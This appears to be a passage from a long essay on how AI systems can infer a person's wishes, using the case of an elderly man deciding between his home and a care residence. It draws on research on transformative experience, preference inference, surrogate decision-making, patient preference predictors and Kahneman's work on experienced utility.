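Norlin also compares full-information accounts with the standard account of colour, on which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of viewer under certain conditions. A single standard viewer can judge the colours of both a lemon and a plum, because looking at one and then the other doesn't turn the viewer into somebody else. If Rosati is right, no single viewer could judge different possible lives in this way.

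Norlin thinks she shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems, not that the adviser is impossible. Ordinary cases suggest that knowledge of different lives is possible but limited. A woman who has lost her faith can often say what prayer used to give her and compare it with what she has now. People trust such comparisons to some extent. But she remembers the devotion without feeling it, and a believer could fairly suspect that her memory leaves out the important part.

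The two lives open to Tomas differ less than sympathy and obtuseness do, but they raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. When someone brings him his dinner, he may feel looked after or useless, depending on whether he has come to enjoy being cared for. His pride in carrying his own shopping up the stairs depends on his not having come to enjoy that care too much.

### Transformative experience

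In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), the philosopher L. A. Paul finds a similar gap in the choices of actual people. She calls an experience transformative when people cannot accurately imagine it beforehand and having it changes some of their core preferences. Her main examples are becoming a parent and, as an invented case, becoming a vampire. Someone facing such a choice can't learn by introspection how the new life would feel, and may care about different things once they are living it.

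Other people's testimony provides only part of the missing knowledge. Paul imagines a man, blind from birth, who is considering an operation that would give him sight. Someone may correctly tell him that green will be his favourite colour, but he will not learn from this what seeing green is like. In Paul's account, he gets around well now but would probably do worse as a sighted person, and his relationships with his wife and children would change. Knowing what sight was like would help him judge whether it was worth these changes.

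The psychologist Paul Bloom replied with a dialogue between a human and a vampire that argues for relying on the evidence. Gut feelings about an unfamiliar life are often wrong, and if vampires reliably love being vampires, that is worth knowing. Suppose Tomas rates his life at home at 6 out of 10, and that among people much like him who moved to the residence, 70% rate their life there at 8 and 30% rate it at 3. The expected rating after a move is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3, or 6.5, which is higher than his current 6 and so supports Bloom's view. Tomas could calculate this without any idea of what the residence is like, and L. A. Paul accepts that expert advice can supply a missing value in this way.

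She objects to treating the result as decisive. People seem very happy and content after a frontal lobotomy, she says, and experts could predict the same for the next patient, but nobody would take that as a good reason to have one. If an experience itself makes people approve of it, their approval is not independent evidence that the choice was right. Suppose people gave the residence an 8 partly because moving changed what they care about, and Tomas, by his present standards, would rate the same life 5. The expected value then falls to 4.4, well below that of his home, and he cannot tell from the ratings alone whether to use the 8 or the 5.

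The lobotomy example is persuasive partly because an outsider can see what the patient has lost. Approval after a change can still be informative, depending largely on the reasons people give for it. Two residents may both have ticked 8. If one says she now has friends to eat with, Tomas can weigh that reason by his own standards. He learns much less from the other if she says "you get used to it".

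In a different reply, the philosopher Jenann Ismael puts more faith in imagination. Paul agrees that people can train it and that novels and films teach a good deal, but she thinks an "epistemic wall" remains. Someone who has seen a graphic film about the Vietnam War should not tell a veteran that they know what it was like to fight there. Paul takes from Ismael that people should try harder, and should give others' testimony more credence than their own imagination would suggest. Reynolds, in *Against Intuitive Horribleness*, is also suspicious of unaided intuition, and connects the literature on transformative experience with how people think about disability. If Tomas finds the residence horrible to contemplate, his reaction shows something about him but is weak evidence about living there.

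Paul answers that the person should decide whether they want to discover who they would become. On this view, someone who believes parenthood would make them happier can still decline it because they prefer to stay who they are, without being ignorant or perverse. Her argument applies to Tomas only to the extent that the move is transformative. If he once spent two years in a barracks, or a long winter in hospital, he already knows something about living on other people's schedules, and the residence would surprise him less than having a child surprises a new parent.

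### What an AI system can learn by reading

An AI system planning care for Tomas may have read thousands of accounts of life in residences, by residents, relatives, nurses and inspectors, but it has never been 82 or lived anywhere. In Sobel's terms, it is an adviser that relies on reports, and its reports are much less complete than the ones he imagined.

Even so, it can learn a lot that Tomas doesn't know from the accounts, including when dinner is, which complaints keep coming up, how long people say they took to settle, and what sort of person tends to move out. It can also look for comparisons that Tomas's own past would let him understand, since testimony about an experience conveys most to someone who has had a similar one. For example, a former soldier's remark that the evenings remind him of the barracks means little to most readers, but it would mean a good deal to Tomas if he had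 served.

Tomas could not learn from any number of accounts what it would be like to lock his front door for the last time. The system could combine what others have written into a moving first-person description, and Tomas might feel that he knew after reading it. He would be mistaken, like the person who has seen the war film. The quality of the writing would not be evidence that the system knew what it was like either.

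Reading more accounts reduces some errors but not others. If 70% of residents are content, a random sample of 100 accounts estimates that share with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 reduces it to about 0.5. But if moving in changed what nearly all the writers care about, the larger sample contains the same change. Real accounts also aren't a random sample, since people with advanced dementia, for example, write very few of them.

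A more ambitious system might simulate Tomas in both places. The amnesia version is easy to arrange in software, because a program can restore the same saved copy before each life. But something would still have to compare the two results, which again raises the problem of who judges and from what point of view. The simulation would also have to be accurate enough for the simulated Tomas to really experience a lonely year, and crazy88 and the co-author worry that such a simulation might create someone to whom its makers have responsibilities.

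Ana's knowledge of the residence also comes from testimony: the surveys and whatever the staff and residents have told her. If she has been there, she knows at first hand only what it is like as a visitor. She has never lived there, let alone as a man of 82 who has given up the house where he brought up his daughter. When she pictures the residence and finds it pleasant, she may be learning how she would like it herself. The system has probably read far more than she has about life in a residence, but she knows her father at first hand and the system doesn't.

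## How well can other people or machines tell what someone wants?

Ana and the system may only need to find out which life Tomas wants, not what life in the residence is like. He has already told them that he wants to stay at home. But people sometimes answer out of habit or to avoid being a burden, so his answer is evidence of what he wants, not proof. His daughter's opinion and a computer's prediction are also evidence. How good is each kind of evidence?

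### One answer, three explanations

The noisy-choice formula could not rule out that a person tends to pick what they rank lower. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which gives each outcome a value for that person, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. This is because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour fits every reward function.

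Suppose Ana asks her father every month whether he would rather live at home or in the residence, and he always says "home". His answers fit at least three combinations of what he wants and how he chooses what to say.

| What Tomas wants | How he turns it into an answer |
|---|---|
| Home | He names the option he prefers |
| The residence | He names the option he likes less |
| Neither more than the other | He says "home" whatever he wants |

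All three explanations predict the same answer next month, so another year of asking would not show which is right. But they call for different plans, and a system that acted on the second would move Tomas out of his house because he keeps asking to stay there.

Simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite, even though most people would say that the first explanation is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. A program can turn the first explanation into the second by reversing both halves, which takes only a few extra symbols however complicated the person is. In this small example, the third explanation is about as short as the other two.

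A believable account of a real person would include some real aims and some real mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it would be *more* complex than any of these three, and they give arguments for this. It would have to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the same number sways them less when they buy wine. Armstrong and Mindermann's results about simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language, which has no agreed definition.

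People judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One might be that someone with time to think and no reason to lie usually names the option he prefers. Ana assumes this about most people without noticing, and she would never take the second row of the table seriously. Her only exception is that she thinks her father is mistaken about the residence, and his monthly answers can't show whether that exception is justified.

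The result limits what an observer can learn about wants, but the observer can still predict behaviour. All three explanations predict Tomas's next answer perfectly. Experiments on preference prediction rely on this. They measure how well somebody can predict what a person later chooses or says, and they assume that this reflects what the person wants.

### Telling a system or showing it

People can tell an AI system what they want or show it choices they have made. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods with 267 American adults. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices on their behalf, and then made 13 more choices themselves. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, received the first 13 choices, and another received the instructions. Participants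 could earn a bonus from the agents' choices, so they had a reason to write helpful instructions.

| What the agent received | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI model wrote after seeing the participant's choices | 73% |
| The participant's 13 choices | 74% |

An agent with no information about the participant was right 65% of the time (top row), because people often make the same choices. Giving it the participant's choices raised its accuracy by nine percentage points, compared with six for the participant's instructions.

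Two choices were enough to match the instructions when they came from the harder questions. Two choices from easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better, only brought the agent to 68%, presumably because nearly everyone answers those questions the same way.

The third row suggests that the information can be put into words but that people find this hard to do. The participants' instructions averaged 239 characters, against 1,546 for the AI-written ones. The gap in accuracy between instructions and choices was widest among people whose choices broke the rules of expected utility. For example, someone may prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both probabilities in the first by four, so an expected-utility maximiser would not switch. Each additional pattern of this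 kind was associated with a drop of 4.1 points in the accuracy of the instructions, but only 2.6 in the accuracy of the choices.

Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Among participants for whom one agent did better, 56% picked that agent, which is not reliably different from the 50% expected by chance.

This is good evidence about small gambles. The later problems closely resembled the earlier ones, which probably helped the agent that had seen the earlier choices. The scoring may also have favoured it. If someone had written "I always grab the safe option and I wish I wouldn't", an agent that followed this instruction would have scored badly whenever the person grabbed the safe option again. Ellis and Huang accept that when words and choices conflict, it may be unclear which shows the true preference. They also found that AI models handle these conflicts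 differently. When the instructions and the earlier choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A user who supplies both kinds of evidence therefore also gets the model's way of weighing them, probably without knowing it.

### Do people know what drives their choices?

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) claim in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* that what people say about their preferences actively misleads designers. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 write 16 imaginary email situations, which varied in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. Fifty office workers each saw 15 pairs of situations and chose the one in each pair where they would rather have an AI draft the reply. Effort predicted their choices fairly well,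 with a correlation of about 0.6 across the 16 situations, while urgency had a correlation of about zero. Yet when the participants ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first.

The researchers then turned the rankings into a rule for predicting the 750 choices. A rule based on what people said was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for one that weighted the four factors equally and 61.3% for one based on how people had chosen.

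Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which overstates it. Participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18 on a scale where 1 is most important, yet the stated-preference rule gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort 30%. That rule correctly predicted only nine fewer of the 750 choices than equal weights did. The rule based on behaviour also appears to have taken its weights from the same choices it was tested on, which would inflate its accuracy. Still, people talked about urgency far more than their choices seem to justify, especially in retrospect. It came up in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing and in 66% of their reflections at the end.

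The third study, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), suggests a different reason why words and choices may seem to disagree. It analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first said how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety in an AI system's answers. Each then held about six conversations. In each conversation, up to four language models answered the same opening message, and the participant rated every answer out of 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 rated answers.

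Chen and colleagues tested whether people who say they value a quality, such as factual content, give higher ratings to answers that have it. They first measured these qualities using simple features of the text, counting numbers and capitalised words for factual content. With these measures, people's priorities made almost no difference to their ratings. The researchers then used other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the answer. When a quality and the priority someone gave it each rose by one standard deviation, the rating rose by an extra 0.93 points on average, compared with 0.08 using the text features. The weak result in the first analysis was therefore at least partly due to how the qualities were measured, although someone who saw only that analysis might have concluded that people don't know what they want.

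The second measure also has two weaknesses. It describes a model's general reputation among participants, not the particular answer, and models that people found strong on one quality tended to seem strong on all. But the effect disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality.

People's specific requests were a better guide to what they wanted than their general priorities. Longer answers got higher ratings overall, but the effect was weaker among people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations. People's general priorities among the surveyed qualities did not predict how strongly they favored longer answers. The software used to find requests for shorter answers missed roughly four in five of them, so these figures are rough.

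In a working paper by Chen and colleagues, knowing about the individual hardly helped predict which of two answers they would rate higher. A model trained on everyone's ratings was right 65.8% of the time. The most useful personal information added 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general added 1.11. The participants did differ in stable ways, especially in how much they rewarded length, but six conversations were too few to learn any one person's pattern. The language models in the study are now old.

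Taken together, the studies suggest that choices are a modestly better guide than words to what someone wants, if the person has made many similar choices. Tomas has not, because although he has lived in the same house for decades, for most of that time nobody offered him a place in a residence. His staying there reveals little about how he would compare the two, so the system will have to rely mainly on what he says. The PRISM results suggest asking him about particular things, such as whether he minds someone else deciding when he eats, as well as whether he values his independence. If he says he values it, the system should be careful how it measures independence. If it counted hours spent alone, for example, it would wrongly treat inviting a neighbour in as evidence against what he said.

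### What relatives get right

Medical researchers have studied for decades how well one person can judge another's wishes, because doctors often have to treat patients who can't speak for themselves. Someone else, called a surrogate, then has to decide for the patient. In many countries the surrogate should use substituted judgement. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, divide this into a factual question about what the patient would choose in the present circumstances if they were able to, and a moral claim that this is the right choice to make for them.

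Ana's father can decide for himself, so she isn't his surrogate. But she is answering the same sort of factual question that surrogates answer, so their track record gives some idea of how much to trust her.

Researchers usually test how well surrogates predict treatment choices by studying people who are healthy or at least competent. They describe an illness, ask each person which treatment they would want, and then ask a relative to guess the answer. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites a systematic review in which surrogates misjudged about a third of such choices. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a review of end-of-life preferences in which the error rate was a third or more.

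Some papers put surrogates' accuracy much lower. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) write that surrogates do "only slightly" better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, citing three earlier papers. Later in the article, they write instead that surrogate accuracy "seems to hover around chance", without a citation.

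*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a later paper by three of the article's authors, distinguishes the review of end-of-life preferences from a single study in which surrogates had to say whether the patient would want to take part in *research*. Surrogates in that study were right only a little over half the time, which is close to chance, but the accuracy found in the review is not. The claim about chance probably comes from applying results about joining research to decisions about treatment, for which the reviews are the better guide.

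Chance is also a poor benchmark. If 70% of patients would refuse a treatment, a stranger who said "refuse" every time would be right 70% of the time, which is more often than relatives are on average. Ellis and Huang's agent reached 65% in much the same way. To find out what a relative's personal knowledge adds, researchers need to compare the relative with a well-informed stranger.

Relatives who are right two times in three may still not know what the patient wants. A daughter who reported what she would want for herself would be right whenever she and the patient wanted the same thing.

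### Preference predictors

If a well-informed stranger can predict someone's wishes as well as a relative can, a computer might be able to do so too. A preference predictor is a statistical or AI tool that estimates what a particular person would choose. In the best-known proposal, from 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler suggested surveying many people about their circumstances and the treatments they would want in various situations, then using the correlations to predict the wishes of patients who can't speak. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer and a chest infection, whose doctors don't know whether she would want intensive care. The predictor would estimate her preference from the answers of thousands of similar people.

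Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the prediction. It could help doctors and relatives discuss the case. It could also be a weak default, which applies unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default, which applies unless there is a compelling reason to think the prediction goes against the patient's values.

Patients seem to like the idea of preference predictors more than ethicists do. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 publications on AI versions and found more arguments against them than for them. It also reports a survey by Wendler and colleagues in which 79% of 1,169 people said they would want doctors to use such a tool if a car accident left them unable to decide.

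One common objection is that a survey is the wrong kind of evidence. Even if most women of a patient's age and background would refuse intensive care, she may have reasons of her own, and respecting her seems to mean acting on those. Earp and colleagues proposed the personalised predictor, or P4, to meet this objection. They would fine-tune a large language model (train it further) on the patient's emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and similar texts. Doctors could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what the patient would want.

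Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, answers with a dilemma:

1. Either the patient's records contain statements that bear on the decision, or they don't.
2. If they do, the family and doctors can read those statements themselves, so they don't need the predictor.
3. If they don't, the predictor will fill the gap with patterns from the general text on which its makers first trained it. It is then guessing from the population, which is what it was supposed to avoid.

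In the first case, Marchegiani thinks the predictor also does some harm, because fine-tuning discards context. A patient may have written "just shoot me if I end up like that" as a joke to a friend twenty years ago. A relative who saw the message and its date could discount it, but the model retains only the words. In the second case, the danger is that the model will still answer fluently and in the patient's own style, so nobody can tell whether the answer is a guess or is based on evidence. She would rather use AI to search the records and show the family what the patient actually wrote, with the date and source, sorted into evidence for and against the treatment.

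The dilemma is convincing where the records contain one or two clear statements, or none, but weaker where they contain many faint clues. Suppose the system finds 20 remarks by Tomas that bear on how he would like to live, and each is only 55% reliable as a sign of whether he would prefer home. If 14 point towards home and 6 towards the residence, and their errors are independent, together they make it about 83% likely that he prefers home. A relative who read all 20 might well see no pattern. A predictor could be useful here without just applying population averages. But it would have to show which remarks it had used, and the errors in one person's remarks are unlikely to be independent.

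Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defended their idea in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* a month before Marchegiani's paper appeared, so they reply to similar worries and not to hers. To the worry that a model might fall back on its general training, they reply that developers can adjust how strongly the personal data counts. They also expect that a predictor could give reasons people could check, such as an email in which the patient said, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to live like that. Finding that email is roughly what Marchegiani's search tool would do. Their main argument is that a predictor can be worth having without being very good, because relatives also work from old memories and partial knowledge, and some patients have no relatives.

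Earp and colleagues say they have not yet finished a detailed prototype of their predictor or formally tested one. A similar predictor has been tested directly. Its developers, who include two critics of the original proposal, used somewhat different machine-learning methods and reported a mean accuracy of up to 70.6% in the journal *NEJM AI*. They described this as equal to or better than typical published estimates for surrogates. That is encouraging, but those estimates come from other studies with different patients and questions, and these differences could easily explain the gap of three or four points between 70.6% and the surrogates' two in three.

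Some supporters also cite a study in which AI agents matched people's answers to a wide range of questions about 84–85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Marchegiani points out that those agents could draw on a full interview with each person. The personalised predictor would instead be fine-tuned on years of scattered messages, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work.

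Funer and Hempeler would put more of the effort into helping people record their wishes while they still can. They argue that an explicit statement is better evidence than an inference. Following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, they also hold that a person who writes an advance directive (instructions for their own future care) is making a decision, whereas a prediction about that person isn't a decision, however accurate. This applies with more force to Tomas, who is competent now and is telling his daughter where he wants to live.

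### Weighing Tomas's word against Ana's

Suppose the system sets aside the authority of Tomas's decision and estimates only how likely he is to prefer home. It starts with even odds. It treats his own statement as 80% reliable, meaning that he would say "home" 80% of the time if he preferred home and 20% of the time if he preferred the residence. It treats Ana's judgement as 68% reliable, about what the reviews find for relatives, and assumes that her errors are independent of his. Tomas says "home" and Ana says "residence".

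If he prefers home, the chance of hearing these two answers is 0.80 × 0.32, or 0.256. If he prefers the residence, it is 0.20 × 0.68, or 0.136. So the probability that he prefers home is

$$\frac{0.256}{0.256 + 0.136} \approx 0.65$$

Ana's disagreement has brought the figure down from 80% to 65%, but her father's word still outweighs hers. The result depends on how reliable she is:

| Reliability of Ana's judgement | Probability that Tomas prefers home |
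|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 68% | 65% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 31% |

The top row is what happens if Ana is projecting. If she would like the residence for herself, and would therefore have said "residence" whatever her father wanted, then her saying it tells the system nothing about him and the probability goes back up to 80%. The system may only suspect this. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that she is projecting, and takes her to be 68% reliable otherwise, the answer is about 76%. (If daughters tend to want what their fathers want, even a projected wish is weak evidence, and the figure stays a little below 80%.)

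The independence assumption may also fail, because Ana's opinion rests partly on the surveys of residents. In the first version of this calculation, the system had read the same surveys and started out 90% confident that the residence was better for Tomas. If it starts there and treats Ana's judgement as new evidence, the probability that he prefers home comes out at 17%. If she is only repeating the surveys, this counts them twice, and the correct figure is 31%.

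A more serious problem with the 68% is that the surrogate studies count whatever the patient says as the right answer. A relative who contradicts the patient is wrong by definition, so the studies can't show how often a relative is right when the two disagree. Ana already knows what her father will say. She is claiming that he would say something else if he were better informed, and nobody has measured how reliable daughters are about that. Applying the 68% to her is therefore an assumption, as is the 80% for Tomas. The calculation is useful mainly because it requires Ana and the system to state their assumptions and shows which ones would change the plan.

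The system could test how well Ana knows her father by asking her to predict his answers to 20 smaller questions, such as whether he would rather eat alone or in company, and to give her own answers too. Then it could ask him. Suppose father and daughter agree on 12 of the questions and differ on 8. If Ana has only been projecting her own preferences onto him, she will get the 12 right and the 8 wrong, for a respectable-looking score of 60%. So only the 8 questions on which they differ test whether she knows him. If she gets 7 of those right, the system should take her more seriously when she says that he has misjudged the residence, and it should ask her what she has noticed.

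## Is how a life feels a better standard than what the person prefers?

Tomas's answer, his daughter's opinion and a preference predictor are all evidence of what Tomas wants. The satisfaction surveys instead measure how people find life at home or in a residence while they are living it. Ana has used them to argue about what her father would want if he knew more. She could argue more directly that if life in the residence would feel better to him, perhaps it would be better for him, whatever he wants.

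### Two meanings of utility

When the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote about utility in 1789, he meant pleasure and pain. Economists gradually came to use the word for the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices, and value learning has inherited that meaning. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, called the first experienced utility and the second decision utility. Economists had mostly dropped experienced utility because they thought nobody could measure feelings or needed to, since rational people who wanted pleasant experiences would choose them anyway.

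An example from Kahneman and colleagues counts against the second reason. A man with severe amnesia owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters, and they have the same decision utility for him even though one hurts him. A value-learning system that observed only his choice of toaster would infer that he doesn't mind the shocks.

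Most experiences last longer than a shock, and people also form expectations beforehand and look back afterwards. Kahneman and his co-authors therefore distinguish five kinds of utility. Suppose Tomas spends a week in hospital:

| Kind of utility | What it would be for Tomas's week |
|---|---|
| Predicted | How bad he expects the week to feel |
| Instant | How he feels at one moment, such as three o'clock on Wednesday |
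| Remembered | How bad he says the week was, once he is home |
| Total | All the moments of the week, added up |
| Decision | How much another such week would weigh in his choices |

### Adding up the moments

Total utility needs a theory, because nobody feels a whole week at once. Kahneman and colleagues start from a graph of how a person feels at each moment, with zero for moments that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They then place three conditions on the total:

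1. Adding a neutral stretch of time doesn't change it.
2. Making a moment feel better never lowers it.
3. Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after.

With a technical assumption about continuity, they prove that these conditions hold exactly when the total ranks experiences by

$$\int_0^T v(u(t)) \, dt$$

Here $u(t)$ is instant utility at time $t$, and $T$ is how long the experience lasts. The function $v$ sets how much each level of feeling counts. It never falls as the feeling improves, and it is zero for a neutral moment.

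The formula needs $v$ because ratings may show which of two moments is worse without showing by how much. For example, one pain might last 60 seconds and be rated 8, while another lasts 90 seconds and is rated 6. If the raw ratings can be added second by second, the longer pain is worse, at 540 against 480. But if a second at 8 is twice as bad as a second at 6, the shorter pain is worse. Kahneman and colleagues can drop $v$ if they also assume that giving two experiences the same number of extra points for the same length of time never changes which one is better.

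The graph records feelings, not activities, so the third condition can hold even when the morning's activity affects the afternoon. A strenuous walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer, which may seem to make the value of the afternoon depend on what came before it. But if the tennis makes the walk exhausting, the exhaustion already lowers the ratings during the walk.

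Under this formula, the order of experiences makes no difference. Ten miserable years followed by ten happy ones have the same total as the reverse, provided that the moments feel the same. Kahneman and colleagues accept this, since they don't evaluate the total from any particular point in time. An 82-year-old thinking about how his life will end may not accept it, but his concern affects the total only by changing how he feels along the way.

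### What people remember

People looking back on an experience tend to judge it by its worst and final moments rather than by the sum of its moments, a pattern Kahneman and colleagues call peak-end evaluation. In a study they summarise, patients at a Toronto hospital rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and rated the total pain afterwards. The examinations lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13, so some patients were uncomfortable for far longer than others. Yet the later rating had a correlation of only 0.03 with duration, compared with 0.67 with the average of the discomfort at the worst moment and in the final moments.

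Someone who remembers in this way can prefer more pain to less. In this invented example, the second episode is the same as the first except for an extra half-minute of milder pain.

| | 60 seconds at pain 8 | 60 seconds at pain 8, then 30 seconds at pain 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain | 60 × 8 = 480 | 480 + 30 × 6 = 660 |
| Average of peak and end | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 | (8 + 6) / 2 = 7 |

The longer episode leaves the better memory even though it has more total pain. It has more pain no matter how much worse an 8 is than a 6, because under the first two conditions, adding a stretch of pure discomfort can never improve the total.

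Kahneman and another group of co-authors tried this with cold water in 1993. Each of 32 people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. Half of them did the short trial first. After both trials, the experimenter told everyone that they would repeat one and let them choose which.

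Twenty-two of the 32 participants (69%) chose the longer trial. For 21 people, the pain had clearly eased during the extra half-minute, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale that went up to 14. Seventeen of them chose the longer trial, compared with only 5 of the other 11. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 37 new people, who did not rate their pain during the trials, 65% chose the longer trial. Most participants knew which trial had lasted longer. Everyone pulled their hand out as soon as the experimenter allowed it, so they weren't trying to show how much pain they could take.

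Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman tested the same idea on 682 colonoscopy patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the instrument in place for about a minute after finishing the examination, which was uncomfortable but for many patients less painful than what had come just before. These patients rated the whole procedure better than the others did. The researchers tried this because patients with a better memory of a colonoscopy might be more willing to have another if they needed it. If so, the extra minute of discomfort could be good for a patient's health, so even here total pain isn't the only thing that matters.

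An AI system that learns from ratings given after the event is learning from remembered utility. If it planned Tomas's physiotherapy from the ratings he gave each evening, it might learn to add ten mildly unpleasant minutes to the end of every painful session.

However, people make this mistake much less often when they can see the options side by side. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention, people who compared descriptions of a short and a long trial almost always chose the short one. The cold-water participants presumably wanted less pain too, and a clear description would probably have corrected their choice. An informed preference would then have served them as well as a record of their feelings.

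These were also short episodes that people could only endure or watch, which is why Kahneman and colleagues call the findings illustrative. A year in a care residence contains good and bad days, and the resident can do something about some of the bad ones, so the peak-end rule may not describe how people remember such a year.

### From mistakes to a different standard

People also make mistakes about the future. Kahneman and colleagues cite two experiments in which people had the same ice cream, yogurt or music again and again for a week. They could not tell beforehand how their liking for it would change. Together with the memory studies, this suggests an argument for judging outcomes by experience:

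1. People mispredict how things will feel and misremember how they felt.
2. Their choices rest on those predictions and memories.
3. So people often fail to choose what would feel best.
4. So their choices are a poor guide to what is good for them.

The third step is about feelings and the fourth is about what is good for a person, so the argument needs a premise connecting them. Either of two would be enough. The first is that people are seeking good feelings when they choose. A choice that leads to worse feelings then fails by the person's own standards, like taking a bus that doesn't go to the beach they want to visit. The second is that good feelings are what is good for people, whether or not they seek them. This applies even to someone who knowingly gives up happiness for something else, but it overrides what that person cares about, and no experiment on memory could establish it.

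Kahneman and colleagues restrict their analysis to cases where "a separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility relevant. They don't think their results justify paternalism. The results weaken the argument that people should be left alone because they know what is good for them, but freedom may still be valuable in itself, and people with the power to coerce others may abuse it.

### The experience machine

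In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a thought experiment that bears on both premises. As Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2010) summarise it in *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?*, an "experience machine" would guarantee a person complete happiness for life, and the person would not know that the experiences weren't real. The argument is that anyone who would refuse to be connected must care about something besides happiness. The parent who would not want a forged letter from a distant daughter is making a similar choice on a smaller scale.

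A common reply is that people may refuse to enter the machine for reasons other than a concern with reality. They may doubt that it will work, even if the example stipulates that it will, or they may be attached to the life they have. To separate this attachment from a concern with reality, we can reverse the example. Suppose someone learns that their whole life so far has taken place in the machine, and that they can leave for a real life they know nothing about. If they would rather stay, but would also have refused to enter, they may just dislike giving up what is familiar. That weakens the argument, though not completely, because many people who decided to stay would still mind finding out that their friends had never existed.

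Refusing the machine also shows only what someone wants. A person who thinks happiness is good for people whatever they want can say that those who refuse are mistaken. So the example counts mainly against the premise that people seek only good feelings. It counts against the other premise only if a person's good has to connect with what motivates them, which was the first of Loeb's two intuitions.

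### Choosing against one's own happiness

Experience machines don't exist, so people's answers about them may reveal little about ordinary decisions. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, the published version of the same research, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked about jobs, rents and family visits instead. They surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. In one scenario, people compared a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep with one that paid $140,000 and allowed six. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

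Asking what people *expected* to make them happier was important. If someone correctly expects to be happier in the first job but chooses the second, a wrong forecast can't explain the choice.

On average, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. The disagreements were not random, though, as the students' answers show. (The percentages leave out students who expected no difference in happiness.)

| Students' choice | Answers that disagreed | Most common disagreement |
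|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 5% | No clear direction |
| Going home for Thanksgiving or saving the airfare | 17% | Happier going home, but would save the money (12%) |
| More sleep or more income | 24% | Happier with the sleep, but would take the income (23%) |
| Highly selective college or more sociable one | 25% | Happier at the sociable college, but would pick the selective one (22%) |
| Following an interest or a practical career | 38% | Happier following the interest, but would pick the career (35%) |

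The researchers included the fruit as a check, because little except enjoyment depends on it. They based the Thanksgiving, college and career scenarios on decisions students had named as important in their lives. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people across the surveys were more likely to choose that option than to expect it to make them happier.

To find out what else the students cared about, Benjamin and colleagues asked them to compare the options on 11 other aspects of life. Each extra point of happiness the students expected from an option, on a seven-point scale, went with a 0.46-point stronger preference for it on a six-point scale. The figures were 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the happiness of one's family, and 0.06 for social status. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices within scenarios,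 and adding the 11 other aspects raised this only to 41%. But in the choice between an interest and a career, adding them raised it from 24% to 37%.

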